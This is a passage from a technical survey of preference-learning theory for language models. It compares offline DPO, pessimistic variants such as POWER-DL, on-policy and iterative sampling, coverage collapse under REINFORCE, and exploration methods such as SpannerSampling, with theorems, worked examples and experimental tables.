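The counterexample refutes a general guarantee for language models, but it doesn't show that the extra supervised loss is useless. It allows only two possible reward functions and breaks the tie between them in the worst way. A large network may be able to represent something close to their average, although no theorem ensures that training would find it. The supervised loss also helps keep the policy from lowering the probability of responses that labellers preferred, which DPO is known to do. The theorem used to defend the loss is valid but applies to a different procedure, so whether the practical version has the same benefit is an empirical question.

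### Comparisons written by another model

Both the chi-squared guarantee and the four-response example assume that the reference policy wrote the compared responses. Public datasets often break this assumption, so a policy that stays near the reference policy may not stay near the data. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) identifies two errors that can result. In Type I reward hacking, a rarely compared bad response looks good by chance. In Type II, a rarely compared good response looks bad, and training makes a good initial model worse.

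In one constructed problem with three responses, the data cover the best response well, but a single unlucky label favours a bad one. With a probability of about 10% or more, DPO, IPO and SimPO (a variant of DPO without a reference policy) fall short by more than 0.15 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. So does $\chi$PO when $\beta$ is at most 1/3. DPO with a supervised loss is not on this list of failures, but it is on the corresponding list of Type II failures.

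Their remedy, POWER, also optimises against the least favourable plausible reward. It replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy term, which favours spreading probability over many responses. Weighting each response by the inverse of its length gives a DPO-like loss on log-probabilities per token, plus a supervised loss on the winning responses. POWER solves the Type I problem, and its worst-case objective yields a policy that competes with any policy the data cover, whatever the reference policy. Deriving the practical loss from that objective again requires conditions on the reward class, so the convexity objection may apply too.

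POWER still fails on the Type II problem, so Rashidinejad and Tian combine it with labels that change during training, and call the result POWER-DL. Each label drifts towards the value at which its pair would no longer change the model. A rare pair has little effect on each update, so its label reaches that value before the model has moved far. A common pair moves the model faster than its label drifts, so the model still learns from it.

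They compared the methods on Llama-3-8B models. These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Method | HelpSteer2, existing responses | HelpSteer2, model's own responses | UltraFeedback, existing responses | UltraFeedback, model's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| DPO with supervised loss | 18.3% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 46.0% |
| $\chi$PO | 11.1% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.3% |
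| SimPO | 25.4% | 43.2% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

As the theory suggests, $\chi$PO roughly matches DPO on the model's own responses and does much worse on existing datasets. The supervised loss makes little consistent difference to DPO, which doesn't strongly support either side of the dispute. POWER-DL has the best score in every column, but pessimism is not the only reason. Like POWER-DL, SimPO divides log-probabilities by length, and it beats DPO in three of the four columns without a supervised loss or worst-case reward.

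### Preferences without a single reward

All these guarantees assume one hidden reward. If preferences are circular, there may be no best response. A common substitute is the minimax winner, the policy whose win rate against its strongest opponent is highest. Huang and colleagues prove that covering this policy is not enough. They give two possible sets of preferences, each with a minimax winner whose worst ratio is at most 2. They show that every algorithm fails by a fixed amount on at least one of the two sets, regardless of the number of comparisons.

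Suppose the data contain only A and B, in equal numbers, and each wins half the time. Under one set of preferences, A beats C, which is not in the data, two times in three, and C always beats B, so A is the minimax winner. A second set swaps A and B, so B is the minimax winner. Both sets fit the data equally well, and whatever policy we choose, some opponent beats it at least 58% of the time under at least one of them.

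With a single hidden reward, a tie between A and B would mean that they are equally good, so they would do equally well against C. We could then do as well as either without knowing anything about C. But to find a policy that no opponent beats, we need information about the opponents. Huang and colleagues show that a version of $\chi$PO that repeatedly trains against its own current policy can succeed under the stronger condition that the data cover a near-best opponent for every policy.

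### What caution costs

Pessimistic methods guarantee performance only relative to policies that the data cover. In the four-response example, the best response has a reward of 1, but the pessimistic policy chooses the safe one, which has a reward of 0.5, and the guarantee ensures no more than that. Pessimism cannot distinguish an untested good response from an untested bad one, and neither can HyPO's KL penalty.

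The penalty can also be far larger than the loss it guards against. In the example where C's reference probability is $10^{-10}$, misjudging C by one point can cause an average loss of at most 0.01, but a chi-squared penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ would subtract about 50,000 points. This is because the penalty depends on the size of the ratio, not on the largest possible loss.

If response B, with its single win, had a true reward of 4, the pessimistic policy would still choose A and give up three points of reward. More training on the same data would not correct this. A few more comparisons of B with the standard answer probably would, but an offline learner cannot collect them.

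## How sampling from the current policy improves coverage

Sampling from the current policy can provide the comparisons an offline learner lacks. Labels on the sampled responses reveal errors on those the policy now favours. If training corrects those errors, the next policy will be closer to the optimal one, and its responses should cover the optimal policy better. Theorists have worked out how much this can speed up learning and how much data the first round needs for the process to work.

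### Iterative on-policy DPO

In the basic form of iterative DPO, each round trains a new policy, $\pi_{k+1}$, on labelled pairs of responses from the current policy, $\pi_k$. The reference policy in the DPO loss is the original model in every round.

Xiong and colleagues gave an early analysis of such loops. In their version, each round fits the reward to all the comparisons so far, including any offline data. The policy that is best under the estimated reward generates one response, and the reference policy generates the other. For a reward that is linear in $d$ features, they prove that within about $d\log d$ rounds, at least one policy has a shortfall no larger than the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the batches grow, and the second, a feature-coverage term, depends on how precisely the old and new data together determine the reward difference between the optimal policy and the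 reference policy.

They expected new responses to shrink the second term considerably, because the policies that generate them approach the optimal one. But their final bound doesn't account for the coverage that new data provide, so it still requires an offline dataset with good coverage. Another version of their algorithm avoids this requirement by seeking responses with uncertain rewards, and needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons for a shortfall of $\varepsilon$. However, uncertainty is hard to estimate for a neural network, and ordinary iterative DPO doesn't estimate it.

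### How the error in one round affects the next

Juno Kim and colleagues supply the missing step in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They prove that, under certain conditions, plain on-policy sampling improves its own coverage. They consider linear softmax policies, which have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)},$$

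where $\phi$ is a known vector of features with length at most 1. The reference policy has $\theta = 0$. The optimal policy has parameters $\theta^*$, at a distance of at most $R$ from zero. (In this section, $R$ is a distance between parameters, not a range of rewards.) The true reward is $\beta\,\theta^{*\top}\phi$, up to a constant for each prompt, so for a given reward, a smaller $\beta$ means a larger $\theta^*$.

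The measure of coverage is again based on features. A policy $\pi$ covers the optimal policy with coefficient $C$ if, in every direction, the features of responses vary at most $C$ times as much under the optimal policy as under $\pi$. Let $C(r)$ be the worst such coefficient among policies whose parameters lie within a distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. It equals 1 when $r=0$ and is at most $e^{2r}$.

Now suppose the current policy is at a distance $r_k$ from $\theta^*$ and DPO trains on $n$ new pairs from it. The fitted preference probabilities then have a mean squared error of order $d/n$ on such pairs, ignoring logarithms. If no preference is too close to certain, the fitted reward gaps are also accurate on average. For a linear reward, an accurate gap means that $\theta_{k+1}$ is close to $\theta^*$ in the directions along which the current policy's responses vary. The coverage coefficient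 limits how much larger the error can be in the directions that matter for the optimal policy. The result is a recursion:

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{\text{constant}}{n}\;C(r_k).$$

A smaller error in one round improves coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. An offline learner always has the initial coefficient, $C(R)$.

A numerical version shows how strong the effect can be. Let $C(r)=e^{2r}$, combine the batch size and all the constants into one number $a$, and suppose that

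$$r_{k+1}^2 = a\,e^{2r_k}, \qquad r_0 = 3.$$

The errors below are for $a = 0.01$. In the offline column, the reference policy generates the same number of pairs and the learner pools them.

| Batches so far | Error with on-policy batches | Error with offline batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

Both learners start with the same batch, and the on-policy learner gains its advantage afterwards. The offline learner would need about 315 batches to reach an error of 0.11. The on-policy error then stops falling because each update in this algorithm uses only the latest batch, and a batch of fixed size leaves some error even with perfect coverage.

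If the batches are a third as large as those in the table, $a$ is 0.03 and the error bound rises from 3 to 3.48 in the first round, then keeps growing with every round. For the bound to fall from 3, $a$ must be below about 0.022, which requires batches at least 45% as large as those in the table. With smaller batches, the learner would do better to keep the policy fixed and pool several batches before updating. Pooling three of the small batches would reduce the error bound to 2.01.

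### The gap between offline and on-policy learning

Kim and colleagues construct problems that are hard for every offline method, because an upper bound for the on-policy learner doesn't prove that an offline learner must be worse. In one version, a prompt has 11 possible responses and the optimal policy is close to uniform. The reference policy gives one response 99.88% of the probability and divides the rest equally among the other ten. Two samples from it differ only about 0.25% of the time, and comparing a response with itself reveals nothing, so only about 250 of 100,000 comparisons are useful. Two samples from a uniform policy would differ 91% of the time.

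For any method that learns from $n$ pairs generated by the reference policy, the construction includes a target for which the expected parameter error is at least of order $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C = C(R)$. An offline learner therefore needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to guarantee an error of $\varepsilon$.

For on-policy DPO, they prove that if each batch has at least order $C$ comparisons, then after $K$ rounds

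$$\|\theta_K - \theta^*\|^2 \lesssim \max\Big\{\frac{R^2}{n},\; R^2\eta^{2K}\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ is a chosen number between 0 and 1. (A smaller $\eta$ requires larger batches.) The error bound shrinks by a factor of $\eta$ each round until it reaches a minimum set by the batch size. An error of $\varepsilon$ then needs a total of about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ comparisons, whichever is larger. These formulas leave out constants, some logarithms and factors that depend on the number of features. They also assume that $\beta$ is about $1/R$, which keeps the true rewards within a fixed range.

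Suppose $C = 10{,}000$ and $R = 10$. For an error of 0.1, the offline formula gives 1,000,000 comparisons and the on-policy formula about 46,000. For an error of 0.01, they give 100 million and 1 million. Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation, because $C$ is multiplied by $1/\varepsilon^2$ in one formula and by only a logarithm in the other. But at high precision, both totals grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and the on-policy advantage approaches a factor of $C/R^2$, or 100 in this example. If the reference policy already covers the optimal policy well, with $C$ below $R^2$, the formulas show no advantage for on-policy sampling.

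### Large batches at the beginning and end

The recursion also suggests how to divide labels among rounds. Reducing an error of $r$ by a fixed factor takes a batch of order $C(r)/r^2$. With $C(r)=e^{2r}$, this ratio is about 45 when the error is 3, 7.4 when it is 1, and 122 when it is 0.1. Early batches must be large because coverage is poor, and late ones because a small error is hard to detect among noisy labels, even with good coverage.

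If $C(r)$ grows somewhat faster than $r^2$, batches can shrink geometrically after the first round, with one large batch at the end. Kim and colleagues prove that the total size of all the batches is then of the same order as the first and last combined. The number of rounds falls to about $\ln R$, regardless of the final precision. A developer can't calculate this schedule exactly without knowing the distance to the optimal policy, but the result is still a reason not to divide a labelling budget equally by default.

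### What happens if the reference policy changes

Some iterative methods replace the reference policy in the loss with the latest policy at the start of each round. This looks natural, since the latest policy is usually the best one so far. But with $\beta$ unchanged, it changes what the method converges to. If every round finds the exact optimum, each one multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, and after $K$ rounds

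$$\pi_K(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is the optimal policy for a penalty of $\beta/K$. In the earlier example with two responses, the reference policy gives the better one, B, a probability of 0.2, and the optimal policy for $\beta=1$ raises this to 0.40. The probability would stay at 0.40 with a fixed reference policy, but with resets it reaches 0.65 after two rounds, 0.97 after five and 0.9998 after ten.

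Always choosing B is ideal if the reward is exactly right and nothing else matters. But if the aim is the KL-penalised optimum, or the reward is only an estimate, the resets gradually remove the protection the penalty was meant to provide. Xiong and colleagues make the same point about methods that use the previous round's model as the reference, where small steps add up until the reward estimate dominates.

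### Learning from score differences instead of labels

When the labeller is a reward model, turning its scores into a winner and a loser discards how far apart the scores were. Reward distillation trains the policy to match that gap, so if one response scores a point higher than another, its implicit reward should also be one point higher. DPO learns only from noisy wins and losses.

Learning can be faster when the labels are not random. A policy that matches the score gaps on $n$ sampled pairs can be wrong only on kinds of pairs missing from the sample, which make up a share of order $1/n$. For a broad class of reward functions, Kim and colleagues prove that the average absolute error falls as $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for on-policy DPO. Reducing the error tenfold then takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times as much. The batches must again be large enough for the initial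 coverage, which this analysis measures with average absolute deviations instead of variances.

The faster rate applies to learning how the reward model ranks responses. The bound also includes the reward model's error, which generating more responses doesn't reduce.

REBEL, an earlier distillation method, resets the reference policy each round and so has the collapse problem. Kim and colleagues propose either keeping the original reference policy or allowing resets but subtracting from the reward model's score the implicit reward that the policy has already learned, $\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. With the subtraction, the resulting score at the optimum is the same for every response, so further rounds leave the policy unchanged.

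### Experiments

Kim and colleagues first tested on-policy DPO on TL;DR summarisation, with a Pythia model of about a billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the model generated two summaries per post and a Pythia reward model with 6.9 billion parameters labelled them. The baseline, offline DPO, made five passes over the first round's comparisons. GPT-5 mini judged the win rates, which rose considerably with on-policy training when averaged over five runs. Offline DPO stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass.

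This result looks like the pattern in the theory, but the on-policy model received five times as many distinct comparisons. A closer test would have given the offline model five batches of new pairs from the original policy, as in the offline column of the numerical example. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the gain came from better coverage and how much from more labels.

For general chat, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback and used the reward model ArmoRM for scoring. The original model had a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0.

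| Method | Offline, final | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% | – | – |
| Preference distillation, fixed reference | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.9% | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 43.6% | 42.9% |
| REBEL with adjusted rewards | – | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 44.1% |

The offline versions of DPO and preference distillation made three passes over fixed data, and offline REBEL made five. Preference distillation trains on the reward model's predicted win probabilities instead of sampled winners.

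On-policy training improved every method with an offline result for comparison, by 4 to 10 percentage points at the best round. It did not reduce general ability. After three rounds of on-policy DPO, for instance, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test rose from 75.9% to 77.3%. The predicted advantage of distillation over DPO is less clear. Preference distillation finished 1.4 points behind DPO on the length-adjusted measure and half a point ahead without the adjustment.

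The evidence for collapse is also weak. REBEL's score fell 0.9 points after its third round, as predicted, but that is a small change on a test with 805 prompts. REBEL also used $\beta = 10^{-6}$ in its first round. With that value, a reward gap of 0.001 should change the ratio of two probabilities by a factor of $e^{1000}$, so an exact solution would have collapsed at once. The trained models were evidently far from the exact solutions that the argument assumes. Early stopping and a low learning rate probably kept them from collapsing.

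An earlier experiment by Xiong and colleagues gave offline and iterative DPO the same number of labels. They used a language model with 3 billion parameters, prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful conversations, and a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. Offline DPO received all 77,000 comparisons at the start, while the iterative version began with 25,000 and collected the other 52,000 over three rounds. The iterative version's average reward was 2.67, compared with 2.15 for offline DPO and 0.27 for the starting model, and it won 67% of direct comparisons judged by the same reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, it scored 65% against offline DPO on 100 prompts, counting a tie as half a win.

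Longer answers may explain part of the improvement. The average length rose from 161 in the first round to 263 in the third, although offline DPO's answers were not much shorter, at 241. In a larger experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 30.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds, or 24.2% when adjusted for length.

Xiong and colleagues also tested a method that collects no new labels. It trains a reward model on the original 77,000 comparisons, uses that model to select and label new responses, and then applies DPO. The selection step, rejection sampling, draws responses from one policy and keeps the higher-scoring ones more often, so the kept responses resemble samples from a better policy. If a typical response scores one point below the best and $\beta$ is 0.1, rejection sampling keeps only about one response in 22,000. Moving through 11 intermediate policies raises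 that rate to about 40% at each step, because each policy covers the next one well.

This method reached an average reward of 2.59, achieving about 85% of the iterative version's gain over offline DPO. When judged by GPT-4, it achieved only about half the gain. In this experiment, a substantial part of the benefit therefore came from new responses and a separate reward model, without new labels from the judge.

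### Conditions and other measures of success

Kim and colleagues' proof assumes that the labeller's choices differ from the true preferences only through Bradley-Terry noise. If the labeller has a consistent bias, the same process converges on the policy that is best by the labeller's standards, and better coverage helps the policy learn the bias faster.

The proof also assumes that fixed features explain the reward and that the best policy is in the linear class. If the best policy is outside that class, some error remains no matter how many rounds one runs. A large network isn't linear and its features change during training, so measuring $C$ with the initial features may not show how informative later comparisons will be.

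The optimal policy's responses must also vary in every feature direction, which is a less obvious condition. If that policy gives one response 99.9% of the time, two samples from it differ only about 0.2% of the time. On-policy comparisons then become less informative as the trained policy approaches the optimal one. This effect appears in the proof as a factor of $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the optimal policy's features in the direction where they vary least. The factor may overstate the practical harm, because the remaining errors mostly concern responses that the policy rarely generates.

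With its constants included, the bound is far too loose for choosing a batch size and is more useful for showing which quantities matter. For ten features, $\lambda = 0.1$, $R = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it requires about 730 million comparisons to guarantee a parameter error of at most 1 with 95% confidence, even with perfect coverage.

The size of the on-policy advantage also depends on what one wants to learn. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measure the shortfall on the KL-penalised objective. Their algorithm generates one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, and each update uses all past comparisons. They prove that the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\log T$, even though the algorithm does no deliberate exploration. Going from a thousand rounds to a million therefore doubles the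 bound, whereas the $\sqrt T$ growth typical of problems without a KL penalty would multiply it by about 32.

The KL penalty makes this possible, because it keeps the optimal policy's probability ratios below $e^{1/\beta}$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The reference policy therefore gives some probability to every response the optimal policy can produce. But the bound also contains $e^{1/\beta}$, so it becomes very large when $\beta$ is small. Wu, Yang and colleagues also prove that if the data cover the optimal policy, an offline learner needs a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ to reach a shortfall of $\varepsilon$. This is consistent with the $1/\varepsilon^2$ in Kim and colleagues' result, because the shortfall on the penalised objective is at most proportional to the square of the parameter error.

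It also fits Huang and colleagues' proof that a KL penalty can leave a shortfall of order $1/\log n$ in true reward. Making the penalty negligible requires reducing $\beta$, and the number of comparisons must then grow as $e^{1/\beta}$.

Finding the single best response can be easier than learning the whole policy. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) studies a learner that fits a reward and then picks the top-scoring response. It assumes that the best response to every prompt beats all others by at least a fixed margin under every reward function the learner considers, so small errors in the fitted reward don't change the choice. Under this assumption, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, even if they all come from the reference policy. An offline learner therefore needs only about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons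 to reach an expected loss of $\varepsilon$. The on-policy version's total loss stays below a fixed limit however long training continues.

Kang's result weakens the case for on-policy data when the reward model only needs to pick the best candidate. But coverage still matters, because the exponential rate includes a constant that depends on the problem. If the reference policy gives the best response a probability of one in 100 million and no other response shares its features, the data will almost never include it, and the constant will be tiny.

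On-policy DPO has the same difficulty in its first round, when all responses come from the reference policy. In Kim and colleagues' worst case, $C$ is of order $e^{\sqrt2 R}/d$. With 100 features and $R=10$, this is about 14,000 comparisons, which a developer could collect. Halving $\beta$ with the same true reward doubles $R$ to 20, and the first batch must then contain about 19 billion comparisons. Many problems have much better coverage than this worst case. A variant in the same paper that adds comparisons designed in advance also doesn't depend on $C$. But ordinary on-policy sampling can improve coverage only after the reference policy has produced enough useful responses to learn from.

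## When on-policy sampling fails to find good responses

On-policy training uses only responses that the current policy generates. If the policy almost never generates a good response, labels on its other responses may not show that the good one is missing. The good response may be rare under the reference policy, or training may make it rare.

### When the best response is rare from the start

Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can get stuck even when there are only two possible responses. In their example, response A has reward 1 and response B has reward 0.5. The reference policy gives A a probability of $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$ and otherwise answers B. Each round adds one labelled pair from the current policy. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a constant chance that every policy in the first

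$$T = \tfrac12\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best possible value of the KL-penalised objective.

With $\beta = 0.05$, the reference policy answers A about 8% of the time and $T$ is only 6 rounds. With $\beta = 0.01$, it answers A once in 268,000 responses and $T$ is about 134,000. The 1/8 figure is conservative. For $\beta = 0.01$, the optimal policy almost always answers A, which gets a reward of 1 with a KL penalty of 0.125. The reference policy's reward is 0.5, so it falls short by about 0.375.

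Online DPO gets stuck because comparing B with itself provides no information. The DPO loss on such a pair is $\log 2$ for every policy and its gradient is zero, so a learner that starts at the reference policy stays there and has the same small chance of producing A in the next round. Over $T$ rounds the policy generates $e^{1/(8\beta)}$ responses, and the chance that none of them is A is about 37%.

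Even when A appears, B wins the comparison 38% of the time. The proof limits the learner to two candidates, the reference policy and the optimal one. If A wins its first comparison with B, the learner switches to the optimal policy. If A loses, the learner stays at the reference policy, and with $\beta = 0.01$ the next comparison between A and B comes 134,000 rounds later on average.

The same argument applies to offline and iterative DPO. Until A appears, the current policy is still the reference policy, so on-policy and offline data come from the same distribution. Collecting pairs in large batches changes when the updates happen, but not how many responses it takes to find A. Xie and colleagues distinguish this problem from the lack of on-policy sampling that others have blamed for DPO's weaker results, and note that RLHF with PPO fails here too.

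$\beta$ matters only relative to the rewards. If the rewards were 10 and 5, a $\beta$ of 0.1 would give the same 134,000 rounds. DPO's usual setting of 0.1 is therefore not automatically safe.

### Why on-policy DPO can still converge quickly

This failure doesn't contradict the theorem that on-policy DPO converges quickly, because the theorem requires a large enough first batch. Kim and colleagues note in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that offline and on-policy DPO both have this requirement. Xie and colleagues' result is about the search for the rare response, which comes before the stage the theorem covers, when the data already contain enough information about that response.

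In the two-response example with $\beta = 0.01$, a first batch of about 400,000 pairs has a 95% chance of including A at least once. If an update then raises A's probability to one half, half of all new pairs will compare A with B, so collecting 1,000 such comparisons takes about 2,000 pairs. An offline learner, which still samples from the reference policy, would need about 134 million pairs for the same number.

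### How training can make the best response rare

On-policy sampling can also fail when initial coverage is good. Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that policy optimization can make the best response extremely rare even when the base model, where training starts, produces it often. They call this coverage collapse.

Their result concerns REINFORCE, the algorithm underlying PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization, another common method for training language models with reinforcement learning). In REINFORCE, the policy generates responses, receives a numerical score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those with high scores. If every response has its own logit, an exact gradient step changes the logit of response $y$ by

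$$\alpha\,\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Because of the factor $\pi(y)$, a rare response gets only a small push, however good it is.

Huang and colleagues construct a problem with one best response, a runner-up that is almost as good, and many worthless responses. The base model gives the best response a probability of 1/6, so its response coverage (the expected number of draws needed to find an optimal response) is 6. The runner-up has a probability of 1/3, and the worthless responses share the other half. The three kinds of response have rewards of 1, $1 - 3\varepsilon$ and 0, where $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall that training aims for.

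For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the average reward at the start is 0.499. The first step raises the best response's logit by $0.084\alpha$ and the runner-up's by $0.166\alpha$, because the runner-up is twice as likely. Each of the 1,000 worthless responses is so unlikely that its logit hardly moves. Average reward therefore rises mainly because the runner-up's logit grows, which takes probability from the worthless responses and eventually from the best one.

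Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE must pass through this state before it can reach a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ and stay there. With the highest learning rate the theorem allows, 0.2, it gives these figures:

| Target shortfall | Response coverage during the collapse | Minimum number of gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Between about 390 and 8,100 | 680 |
| 0.0001 | Between about 10 billion and 220 billion | 57 billion |

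The average reward rises throughout the collapse, so a developer watching only that number would see steady improvement. The theorem assumes exact gradients, so sampling noise does not cause the collapse. By contrast, 17 draws from the base model would include the best response 95% of the time.

Recovery is slow because the best response's logit moves in proportion to its probability. If that probability has fallen to one in a thousand and the runner-up has nearly all the rest, each step raises the best response's logit by only about $0.000003\alpha$ when $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

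A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. For the final shortfall to be as small as 0.001, $\beta$ must be at most about 0.0022. A penalty that weak adds only 0.015 points to the learner's reward for a response whose probability has fallen a thousandfold. The penalty may still help, since the theorem's minimum number of steps is 680 with it and about $4\times10^{25}$ without it.

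The practical harm is probably smaller than the theorem suggests, because a policy that always gives the runner-up falls short by only $3\varepsilon$. In the second row of the table, the long delay is therefore in gaining just 0.0003 points of reward. The loss is more serious if the best response has value that its score doesn't capture.

Huang and colleagues also simulated a problem with a larger gap, in which the best response had a reward of 1, the runner-up 0.8 and 100 others zero. The base model gave the best response a probability of 1/16. REINFORCE with a fixed KL reference took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. The simulation shows that collapse can also delay larger improvements, although it involved no language model.

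### Resetting the reference policy

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose replacing the KL reference with the latest policy at regular intervals. Each round starts from the current policy, uses a strong KL penalty to keep the next policy close, and takes several gradient steps. In their simulation, resetting the reference every 100 steps reduced the number of steps needed to reach 0.99 from 7,364 to 2,911, and resetting every 10 steps reduced it to 520.

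Resets help because they allow a strong penalty without tying the final policy to the base model. A round that finds its exact optimum multiplies probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, which doesn't depend on how likely a response already is, so the best response never loses ground to any other. In the theorem's example with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, one exact round with $\beta = 1$ raises the best response from 16.7% to 24.4% and the runner-up from 33.3% to 48.7%. After $t$ exact rounds, the shortfall in reward is at most

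$$\frac{\beta \log \mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}}{t},$$

where $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's response coverage. With $\beta = 1$ and a coverage of 6, about 1,800 rounds guarantee a shortfall of 0.001. A fixed reference would need a penalty hundreds of times weaker.

Real training finds each round's optimum only approximately, and the errors can build up. For a shortfall of 0.01 with the same coverage and $\beta$, the general theorem requires 249 rounds, each ending within about $6\times10^{-9}$ nats of its optimum. It then guarantees that, on at least 80% of prompts, every policy during training produces an optimal response at least half as often as the base model does. Huang and colleagues say developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round, which is unlikely to bring a policy that close to the optimum.

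Kim and colleagues advise against resets, because repeated rounds push the policy towards a single response instead of the KL-penalised optimum. Huang and colleagues agree on the mathematics but welcome this push, because they want to maximise reward. Maximising the score may be what the developer wants when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, but the protection of a fixed reference matters more when the score comes from a reward model fitted to old comparisons.

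### Which methods the guarantees cover

These results concern scored rewards, not preference labels. Only one variant, an on-policy form of REBEL, uses pairs of responses, and its policy still learns from the difference between the two responses' scores.

The other guarantees cover simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with resets, and the squared-loss method used to train the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models. Huang and colleagues bound both the number of samples and the number of gradient steps for linear softmax policies whose features also determine the reward. For PPO and REBEL, both bounds grow in proportion to $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}/\varepsilon^3$, so reducing the shortfall $\varepsilon$ tenfold multiplies them by about 1,000. For the Kimi method, the factor is about 3,200. Another result covers more general policies trained with a clipped form of PPO, which limits how much a change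 in a response's probability can affect an update. This result bounds only the number of samples and assumes that the optimisation in each round succeeds.

Huang and colleagues also warn that online DPO with a fixed reference is prone to coverage collapse. They argue this for a version that fits score differences with a squared loss, because it has the same optimum as REINFORCE with a KL penalty. A shared optimum is not enough to justify the warning, since two methods can reach the same optimum by different routes. The warning is well founded if the learner takes one gradient step on each fresh batch, because the expected step then points in the same direction as REINFORCE's. The theorem does not apply if the learner fully minimises the loss on each batch.

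Recipes for training reasoning models differ in how they handle the KL penalty. DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL periodically reset the reference, while other successful recipes, including DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, have no KL penalty. Collapse evidently doesn't stop all useful progress in such training, though the policies may still lose some good responses.

### Fewer labels, but not less computation

A method that explores deliberately can find a rare response without first labelling hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask whether such a method still needs a base model with good coverage. They count separately how many responses someone must score and how many the model must generate.

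Preference learning doesn't need good coverage to keep the number of labels low. For linear softmax policies with $d$ features, Xie and colleagues' exploratory version of DPO needs a number of labels that grows as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, however rarely the base model produces good responses. But nobody knows how to carry out its updates efficiently in general, even for these simple policies.

Foster and colleagues prove that poor coverage makes some problems expensive for every method that finds responses by sampling. With rewards that differ by at most one point, a method must either have at least an eighth of all possible responses scored or generate a number of samples of at least the order of

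$$\min\big\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C\big\},$$

where $C$ is the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probabilities to the base model's. With $\beta = 0.05$ and 8,000 features, the first two terms are both about 22,000. The required number of samples then grows with $C$ until it reaches that level.

In the proof, only one of many responses is good. A method could find it by drawing about $C$ responses from the base model. It could instead change the policy's parameters to make that response likely, but this works only if the parameters point in nearly the right direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of features. The bound therefore holds even for a learner that can sample from any policy in the class.

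Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that generates many responses but asks for few scores:

1. The base model generates pairs of responses, and the algorithm requests scores only when a pair's features differ in a direction that earlier pairs covered poorly.
2. The algorithm fits a reward to the scored pairs and ignores its predictions in directions that remain poorly covered.
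3. It draws more responses from the base model, keeps those with higher predicted rewards more often, and has the kept responses scored to improve the fit.

The limit on the number of scores doesn't depend on $C$, while the limit on generated responses grows in proportion to it. If good responses are 1,000 times rarer, the developer may have to generate 1,000 times as many responses but need not pay for more labels. This is useful when people provide the labels. The algorithm can identify an unusual response before anyone scores it, but only if the features capture what makes it unusual. The main analysis uses numerical scores, but Foster and colleagues say the algorithm extends readily to preferences.

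The extra sampling continues after training, because each answer from the finished policy takes about $C$ draws from the base model. Foster and colleagues justify this sampling by proving that methods that explore only by training a sequence of linear softmax policies, as exploratory forms of DPO do, cannot always keep both the number of labels small and the running time reasonable, even when coverage is good.

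Exploring one step at a time can reduce the computation needed to find a good response. Suppose a good response depends on ten choices, and the base model makes each one correctly 10% of the time. On average, it produces the whole response once in 10 billion attempts, but if the earlier choices are already correct, it gets the next one right once in ten attempts. Foster and colleagues show that the running time can depend on token-level coverage instead of whole-response coverage if a model that writes one token at a time can represent the optimal policy with suitable features.

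The lower bound also assumes that every response comes from the learner's own sampling. If a person or a stronger model supplies the hidden response, the learner doesn't need to search for it. This is one case where off-policy data can provide something that on-policy data could not without an impractical amount of sampling.

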